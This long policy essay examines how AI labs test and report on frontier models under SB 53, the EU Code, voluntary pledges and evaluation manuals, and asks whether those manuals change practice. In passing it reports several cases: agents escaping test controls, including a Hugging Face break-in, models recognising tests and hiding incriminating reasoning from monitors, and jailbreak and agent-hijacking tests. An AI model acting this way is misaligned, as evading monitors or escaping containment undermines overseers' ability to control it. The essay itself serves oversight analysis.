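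On 29 September OpenAI published its own best practices for reinforcement learning. They include penalising models that exploit flaws in their tasks, keeping tamper-proof records of what agents do, and setting limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the lab blocks the run. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out.

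OpenAI's November account covers those stages too. The safety review before internal deployment is close to what METR asked for in 2025, and OpenAI now also monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. The review matters a great deal because, once the model is deployed internally, employees can connect it to the internet and to the company's code and messages. OpenAI then depends more on the model behaving well, and the quality of the review is limited by the quality of the tests of that behaviour.

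Anthropic's main change, announced with its 9 October report, was to suspend live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent most repeats of the incidents that happened in tests, but not of those that happened while staff were using Claude for ordinary work. However, offline tests can understate what a model could do for a real attacker. A lab can build a copy of part of the internet for its tests, but the less convincing the copy, the more likely a model is to detect that it is fake.

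## Whether labs do and report what the manuals ask

Outsiders know about most of these tests only from the labs' own accounts, so they usually have to compare those accounts with a manual to find out whether a lab follows it. The fullest accounts often go to regulators instead of the public.

### What labs have to report

The main public account of a lab's testing is the system card. Labs started publishing these voluntarily, but California now requires some of what they contain. SB 53 covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These companies must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the report must give basic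 facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The largest developers must also cover their risk assessments and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks. A system card that includes all this counts as the report.

The EU asks labs to report more, but fewer people see what they report. A lab that signed the EU Code sends the AI Office a Model Report before release, and the public may get only a summary. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one of the requirements, which is that the lab describe how people have used the model and are expected to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The EU's threshold is also a tenth of California's, so a lab may have to send the AI Office a report on a model that SB 53 doesn't cover.

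Labs must also send California some private reports, including regular summaries of risks from internal use. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These rules don't settle how a lab should describe an individual test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a voluntary standard for describing benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities. Its first version has 28 criteria. For example, a lab should give the number of questions, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and an example question. It should also explain which results would have changed its conclusion.

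### Promising a test, reporting it and proving it

Suppose a lab promises in its public safety framework to run an uplift study before every major release. If the next system card gives the study's result, the lab has reported that it kept the promise. To prove it, the lab would have to let somebody check the records, including those showing how it recruited the participants and whether the control group secretly used AI.

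Scores for labs often combine what labs promise, what they report and what they do. The quality of a lab's framework may not match how thoroughly the lab tests its models. Researchers mostly assess promises and reports because those are what they can read.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that California's law, SB 53, has the same weakness because it makes companies describe what they do but not prove that it works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the law provides no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

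That makes whistleblowers unusually important. SB 53 forbids labs from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. But of nine labs the Future of Life Institute looked at in 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed assessment of labs' promises is by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so readers can check the scores.

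Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Even a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 54%. It would have scored 75% in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, so labs could improve a lot by copying each other. In risk analysis, which is closer to testing, such a company would have scored only 39%.

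Part of the problem is vague wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A lab might promise not to release a model if the risk of biological attacks is unacceptable, then find that the model raises novices' success rate in an uplift study by 10 percentage points. It could still release the model, and nobody could show from the framework that it had broken its promise.

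Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. Their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of risks, such as weapons and hacking. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who could at least check whether the company had tested for the listed risks.

But low scores don't show that the labs ignored the manuals. Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with practice in much older industries, and accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and warn that a framework may not reflect what a company does. A lab that scored 18% could be testing its models much better or much worse than its framework suggests.

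### What the reports leave out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM criteria to score three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the description independently before all three discussed it. They then gave the labs' safety teams a chance to object.

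The three model cards chosen for marking against STREAM were already among the most detailed. Some other companies had published no card for their best model, or had written too little about biology and chemistry to be worth marking. The labs wrote all three cards before STREAM existed, so the marks show what they reported at the time but not whether they follow the standard.

Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were at least partly met by at least one card, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No card met the other seven. No card gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have overturned the lab's conclusion. Descriptions of individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's description of one biology test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and its description of another met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best description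 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's best met 5 of 19.

Missing details like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI gave o3 and its older model o1 the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory protocols that have gone wrong. It used an easier version, in which the model picks a single correct answer. Both models scored 59%, so o3 looked no better than o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the version it recommends, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

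OpenAI stated which version it had used, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so this doesn't look like an attempt to hide anything. It would matter more today because two matching scores can help a lab avoid outside testing under the EU Code.

Google DeepMind's model card compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Someone who read only the card would have learned that Gemini was improving, but not that it did about as well as experts on these tests.

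Anthropic's card reported a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to plan something difficult or just remember facts. With so few questions, a score near 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 17 percentage points either side.

### Marking a system card from 2026

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, more than a year after those three. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for hacking ability, so its safeguards deserved a close look. One of OpenAI's tests used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking, and measured how often the model refused to give unsafe help. The table marks OpenAI's description of this test on six things a reader would need to compare it with the manuals.

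| What a reader needs | What OpenAI gives for this test | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It measures resistance to known jailbreaks | Met |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence intervals | Met |
| Elicitation | Other AI models wrote the prompts to break older GPT models; half came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data | Partly met |
| Outside tester | None for this test | Missing |
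| Testing period | None | Missing |
| Limits | The test leaves out the filters that protect the released product, and older models' scores don't represent ordinary use | Met |

In a test of safeguards, elicitation largely means how hard the attackers try. These attackers were trying to break older models, so Astra's high refusal rate shows mainly that it resists the kinds of attack that worked before. The test doesn't show how the same attackers would do against Astra. OpenAI partly makes up for this with another test, which more closely resembles an attack by a persistent criminal. The attackers read the model's answers and change tactics, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a set budget.

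The missing outside tester is less serious than it looks, because OpenAI names Gray Swan, a security startup, as a partner in tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent. OpenAI also mentions outside jailbreak testing in its overview, and Britain's AISI tested Astra before its release. A lab can report one test in a system card well and another badly, so a single mark for the whole card would be misleading.

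Even a well-described result may be weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks and found that Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour. Readers can't work out the size of this effect, but it may be small, because OpenAI saw evasion mostly when it told the model to evade, and its other tests also suggest that Astra behaves better.

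OpenAI keeps a list of changes at the top of the card. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the original test wrongly. OpenAI deserves some credit for admitting this publicly, but the wrong scores had been up for almost three weeks, and most readers would have had no reason to doubt them.

Labs also spread information over several documents, which makes their cards hard to compare. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic names the hacking tests on which Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5. The card refers readers to an August 2026 risk report for more on Anthropic's "increased uncertainty" after the summer's incidents, and the public version of that report has redactions. Someone who assessed only the card would probably underestimate how much Anthropic had reported.

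### How nine labs compare

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the labs in six areas. The table gives the overall results and those for the two areas closest to what the manuals cover.

| Lab | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
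|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The overall grade is a poor guide to how well a lab tests its models because it also reflects things like privacy, military contracts and whether the lab answered the institute's survey. On risk assessment, the area that covers testing, the top three labs all got a C+, and the institute put OpenAI slightly ahead. xAI did better than Z.ai and Alibaba in this area but came below them overall, largely because it failed on current harms. The reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images, some of children.

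The reviewers found that the three leading labs had documented their tests, used versions of their models that don't refuse, and worked with outside testers. But no lab had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the institute selected. The Frontier Model Forum's approach lets a lab skip this step if cheaper tests rule out the danger. That exemption seems unlikely to explain the missing trials at the leading labs, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was already about level with experts on biology benchmarks in 2025. A lab might also assume that its model is dangerous and add strong safeguards, which would make a trial less urgent.

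Almost no lab had its own tests independently reviewed. Only OpenAI disclosed how outside testing related to internal use, and it said outside testers finished only after the company had been using the model broadly for some time. The institute told OpenAI to assess those risks earlier. By the time OpenAI released Astra in September, it was running alignment tests that could block a model from internal use.

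xAI has a framework and signed the EU Code's safety chapter, but one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its testing. It had published no results on whether its models could do AI research, and its framework didn't connect crossing a threshold with a decision about release. For the first time since the Index began, it also didn't answer the survey.

The Chinese labs DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are harder to judge because they have no published safety frameworks. Z.ai and Alibaba still got a D- in that area because reviewers gave them some credit for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai answered the survey, and the institute considered it more open than its Chinese peers. Alibaba had disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

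Chinese companies have to send security assessments to the authorities, so they may be testing their models even if they publish no reports. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for this reason. But much of the required testing covers risks such as political content, so a company could do all of it carefully and still learn little about whether its model helps with biological weapons.

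Mistral, a French company, came last even though it signed the EU Code and the EU has some of the strictest rules in the world. The reviewers found no published safety framework. This isn't necessarily a breach of the Code, because either Mistral's models fall outside the safety chapter or the AI Office should have a document that the public hasn't seen.

The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. A lab that tests well but publishes nothing could therefore get a lower grade than one with poor tests and well-written reports. Readers can't reproduce the grades either, because each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator and the individual grades are confidential. A letter grade can also mean little. OpenAI scored just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute gives it a C in its table but a C+ in its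 text.

### SB 53's first year

Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking California's law about six weeks after it took effect. The accusation concerned the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

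OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, although it agreed the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had used the model's safety report to clarify when those safeguards were necessary. Both sides relied on public documents, which is roughly how SB 53 should work. But they disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, so even complete evidence about its safeguards wouldn't have settled the argument. A lab shouldn't get much credit for keeping a promise if it explains what the promise means only when it releases the model.

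The July break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different gap, since OpenAI apparently didn't have to report it under SB 53. The law is about catastrophic risks, which *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Jefferson Public Radio, 2026) describes as incidents with 50 or more deaths, chemical or biological weapons, or more than $1 billion in theft or damage. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can also count.

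In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies to recommend wider reporting rules and independent checks of labs' frameworks. He had just signed two laws on AI auditors. From 2029, anyone who carries out certain AI audits in California will have to register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Labs still don't have to hire an auditor, but an audit can help reduce their liability if their AI causes harm.

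An expert panel went further in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel recommended mandatory independent audits, and incident reports within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The panel also suggested that the state could assign auditors to labs. This would address a problem Rif Saurous of METR had described to state senators: auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with labs so they can keep working with them.

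The same week, on 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. His office accused it of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He can pursue both claims without showing that the break-in was reportable under SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He also says the break-in was one of 80 known incidents.

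OpenAI says it has made an extensive and open effort to understand what went wrong, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims. The case is about the difference between reporting a safe test and running one, and the state can demand evidence that no system card contains. It served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office doesn't yet know the full scale of the problem because, the office says, OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions.

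Ziosi and 12 co-authors reviewed the law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, that month. They call it a critical first step and see its main purpose as producing evidence for later policy. A year after it passed, they still see some basic design questions as open for California to decide, including which companies policies like SB 53 should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to increase its supply of evaluators and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

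The review's writers know the subject well, but some now have a stake in its findings. One has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California office that receives the incident reports, and one of their advisers has joined OpenAI.

### Why labs hold back detail

Labs have several reasons not to publish more. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues discuss the main ones for models used internally, and most also apply to other models. A competitor could learn about a lab's research plans from how much computing power the lab gives a model. An attacker, or a misaligned model, could use a description of the lab's monitoring to evade it. Frequent testing and reporting also take staff time.

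xAI has taken the commercial argument to court, though over a different California law, which makes companies disclose information about their training data. Its lawsuit calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that the data is valuable because it isn't public.

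Labs also keep test questions private to avoid contamination, and questions about weapons could be dangerous in themselves.

Critics mostly reply that labs have options between full disclosure and secrecy. Charnock and colleagues suggest that labs publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A lab could also publish some facts after a short delay, when they are less useful to competitors. To limit the work, it could report an internal model's benchmark scores after each major update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. Labs already share some of this information when it suits them. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

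For dangerous test questions, STREAM similarly lets a lab publish one example with the harmful parts blacked out, or withhold a detail and have an outsider confirm it. Reed and colleagues gave credit for such confirmation in their marking.

A lab may still not want regulators to know how it uses a model, because they might object to what they learn. Charnock and colleagues accept that nothing can fully remove this risk, but argue that a lab is better off finding a problem before it causes an incident. That may be true in the long run, but a manager with a release due next week could easily disagree.

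Labs have much stronger reasons to keep some details secret than others. An attacker might well learn something from the exact prompts that testers used to get a model's best performance, or from a list of what a monitor looks for. The number of test runs, the confidence interval and the number of days an outside tester had seem unlikely to help an attacker. A lab could publish those figures for nearly every test with little downside, and outsiders could then check whether it had met several of the manuals' demands.

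## Whether the manuals change what labs do

A lab that published all of those figures and met every demand might have run the same tests if no manual existed. A manual has changed a lab's practice only if the lab made a change that the manual asks for and wouldn't have made it without the manual.

Outsiders can sometimes check the first two conditions from public documents. The last is harder to check, because at least four other causes can produce the same match. Each cause tends to leave different evidence.

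| Other explanation | What outsiders would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The manual recorded existing practice | The practice is older than the first draft |
| An incident forced the change | The lab acts within weeks and fixes whatever went wrong |
| A law or government pressure forced it | Changes cluster around official deadlines, mostly at companies the government can reach |
| Customers or competitors did | Labs copy one another, or drop a costly practice that competitors do without |

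Crediting a manual only when a lab's testing changes is also slightly too strict. A manual could lead a lab to keep a test it would otherwise have cut to save time. Outsiders would see no change, so they would probably never credit the manual.

### The Seoul pledges

The best evidence that a written request changed anything comes from a pledge rather than a testing manual. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to follow "current best practices", including internal and external red-teaming, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined just before the Paris summit.

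By December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. According to its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the 20 signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on devices. When the Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its index in June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework and were about 16 months late.

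Three of the twelve frameworks are older than the pledge. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The other nine came later, several of them in the week of the Paris summit, when they were due. The pledge, or the embarrassment of missing its deadline, very likely played a part. Companies may also have wanted frameworks because Anthropic had one, but that wouldn't explain the timing.

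The rise from three frameworks to twelve makes the change look a bit bigger than it was. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had published outlines of their safety policies before the British summit of 2023, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, but METR doesn't count these as frameworks.

The later frameworks also tend to commit companies to less. METR looked for nine common elements, such as conditions for halting development and a commitment to bring out a model's full ability in tests. The three older frameworks, in their 2025 versions, have all nine. Of the nine later ones, only those from Meta, G42 and Microsoft do. Cohere's has no conditions for halting either development or deployment, although the signatories had promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below their thresholds. The pledge apparently did more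 to get companies to publish frameworks than to get them to include the most demanding commitments.

Some companies signed the pledge but didn't even produce a document. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). None of the three Chinese companies that eventually signed is among METR's twelve, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, which didn't sign. Perhaps the pledge mainly influenced companies whose own governments or journalists were likely to ask about it.

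A study of an earlier set of pledges measured whether companies' conduct matched them, but not whether the pledges caused that conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using what each had published by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Companies that had signed earlier generally scored higher, and the top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum.

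The early signers may have done better because they had more time to act on the pledge, or because the companies that were already doing the most signed first. Wang and colleagues scored each company only once, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. They point out that the White House never set up a way to monitor the pledges, and they want companies to disclose whether they did anything because of them.

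The next White House pledge will be hard to assess for the same reason. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord committing them to internal controls, a team to oversee those controls, independent outside assessments, and a board committee that receives the results. bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* judges that the commitments don't go much further than existing ones, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to host outside testers. If both companies host testers next year, that will be evidence that they are following the accord, but not that it changed what they do.

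### Outside testing and the EU Code

The EU Code is a better case in principle, because outsiders can compare its usual minimum of 20 business days with earlier practice.

Labs don't seem to have moved towards that figure in the months after the code came out. In September 2024 METR had OpenAI's o1-preview for 6 days and o1-mini for 12 before its evaluations ended, according to miclchen. The median of these and the reported periods for GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 is about a week, the same as for models released between the code's publication in July 2025 and April 2026. The longest period after publication was METR's three weeks with GPT-5, but METR received its first version of that model on the day the code came out, so the final text can't have prompted that arrangement, although the drafts might have.

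This is weak evidence that the code had no effect. Labs choose which periods to disclose, the testers differ, and some figures are in calendar days and others in working days. The comparison also ends before August 2026, when the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so it covers a period in which labs had much less reason to change.

Figures from after August 2026 will be harder to interpret because the US government finished its own voluntary framework that month. If testing periods doubled in the autumn, European enforcement and American pressure would both be plausible causes. NIST had also announced agreements with more labs in May, and said it had renegotiated the older ones to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan.

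Outside testing is older than the code. By September 2025, OpenAI had worked with CAISI for more than a year, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI's testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate websites for its user. They combined these with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says its work with CAISI and UK AISI led to real improvements in security. The effect of this kind of testing is usually easier to trace than the effect of a manual, because the testers report a particular flaw and the company fixes it.

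### The reasons labs give

By November 2026, OpenAI had cut back standing privileges in its research systems and was isolating risky work so that a single breach wouldn't open a path to the internet. These measures resemble the practices NIST, the NSA and CISA recommended in October, and could easily be mistaken for a response to them.

But OpenAI announced those changes on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), citing the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. It also acknowledged that its monitoring hadn't previously covered all training and other runs that used tools. The timing and the content both fit a response to an incident.

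OpenAI could have picked up some ideas from NIST's May workshop on AI incidents, though it doesn't mention the workshop. Labs may also have influenced the practices. A task group on agent monitoring and containment, in a NIST-run consortium, commented on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Any labs that took part could have drawn on the summer's incidents.

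Labs sometimes cite a text as the reason for a change. Anthropic published a new framework in December 2025 because California's SB 53 was about to require one. OpenAI published its own in May 2026, citing SB 53 and the EU Code (OpenAI, 2026). These documents meet all three conditions fairly easily, since neither company would have had much reason to write a compliance document without these texts.

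It is much less clear that the companies changed any tests. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says much of the new framework reflects practices the company had followed "for years". OpenAI kept its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says the two overlap, but that only the new one depends on the laws' thresholds for computing power.

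In these accounts, the labs may understate how much the rules changed their testing, because a lab that admitted to starting an important test only because of a law would reveal a gap in its earlier testing. But a lab that wants a regulator's goodwill has some reason to exaggerate the change.

### Frameworks that became weaker

Anthropic argued in December that SB 53 would stop labs from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later it dropped one of its own best-known commitments, though it did so openly.

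Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the new policy replaced an all-or-nothing trigger with more flexible responses.

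By then Anthropic had signed both the Seoul pledge and the EU Code, and SB 53 was in force, but none of them prevented the change. The Seoul pledge lets companies revise their approach if they publish their reasons, as Anthropic did. SB 53 could do little to enforce the old promise because Anthropic had put its legal commitments in the separate framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Of the four rival explanations, competition fits this case best, and here it weakened a commitment.

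The new policy did add some promises that are easier to check. Anthropic aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that was at least as good at finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this work in October 2026. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had named the comparison and the date in advance.

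On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, nine months after dropping its promise to pause training. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that safety and security measures had to keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also proposes principles for legislation, so the pause may be partly meant to persuade lawmakers. Pausing releases is also less drastic than pausing training. Still, Anthropic looked less committed on paper in February but was acting more cautiously by the end of the year, so a lab can be more or less cautious than its framework suggests.

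At least one other lab weakened its promises before Anthropic did. Stelling and colleagues found in 2025 that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat unless labs log their changes and the reasons for them.

They also found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models. If each lab may release a model that adds only slightly to the danger from those already available, five labs could each add a small amount in turn. Together they could reach a level of risk that none would have accepted in one step, even though every lab had followed its framework.

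### What happened with surgical checklists

Medicine has a well-studied short manual, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist. It has an operating team stop at three points, for instance to confirm the patient's identity and that nobody has left a sponge inside. Haynes and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009 that after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist, deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and serious complications fell from 11% to 7%.

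Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. In a 2014 study in the same journal, Urbach and colleagues compared death rates at 101 of these hospitals in the three months before and after they adopted one. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, which was not a significant fall. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

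One likely explanation is that teams marked checklist items as done without having the conversations the items called for. The eight hospitals in the first study had chosen to take part, trained their staff and had people collecting data on what happened. A hospital ordered to use the checklist could report full compliance with much less effort. Similarly, a lab could record that it "performed elicitation" after spending an afternoon rewriting prompts.

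The checklist may still have helped in Ontario. The data were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, and Ontario's death rate was already low. The 2009 study had no comparison group. Something else at those hospitals could have improved at the same time, so the change might have happened without the checklist.

The comparison with AI is imperfect. Urbach and colleagues could count deaths across more than 200,000 operations, but labs release few frontier models and hope that none ever causes a catastrophe. If none does, nobody will know whether the testing helped. Surgeons also already knew how to do most of what was on their checklist, but nobody yet has a reliable method for some steps in the AI manuals, such as detecting when a model recognizes a test without saying so.

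### A study that could settle the question

A useful study would begin before a manual has had time to influence testers much. NIST's draft guide to uplift studies is a good candidate because it is so new that researchers could still collect records of how testers worked before it appeared.

To tell whether the manual from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has influenced labs, researchers should look closely at its more arbitrary recommendations. Many teams would report a confidence interval anyway. But if several began dividing their questions into exactly the proportions the manual suggests, they would almost certainly have got the idea from it.

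The researchers would also need to compare against a type of testing that the guide doesn't cover but that incidents, laws and competition affect equally. Suppose the final guide asks teams to write down in advance which result would worry them, and the share of uplift studies that do this rises from 30% to 70%. In expert red-teaming, which the guide doesn't cover, the share rises from 30% to 50% at the same labs. The best estimate of the guide's effect is then the difference between the two rises, 20 percentage points. This might be an underestimate, since red-teamers could read the guide too.

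Random assignment would give even stronger evidence. NIST can't keep a public document from half the labs, but it could offer testing teams training and technical help with the guide, in random order. Teams still waiting would be the comparison group. This would measure the effect of the guide with support. Judging by the Ontario experience, that may be quite different from the effect of publishing the guide alone.

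The researchers couldn't measure the results from system cards alone, because a team could change its reporting without changing its tests. They would also need dated test plans, logs and interviews with staff. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) finds little evidence that anyone checks whether labs comply with their safety frameworks, and discusses giving internal auditors access to this kind of material. These auditors could supply the data without revealing a lab's secrets to outsiders, though someone independent should check a sample of it.

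The study also needs an outcome to measure in place of deaths. Researchers could train models to have a hidden but harmless skill, such as reading an invented code, that appears only if testers use the right tools or prompts. They would then record how many teams find the skill. With 25 teams in each group, the study would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 80%, but only about a 10% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%. There are too few frontier labs to supply 50 independent teams, so government institutes and private testers would have to take part, and the result would apply less directly to the labs.

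If the teams that got help changed their methods and found more of the hidden skills than the other teams, the guide and the training would have improved testing. If they changed their methods but found no more, the finding would be close to the Ontario result, provided the study had enough teams to detect a worthwhile improvement.
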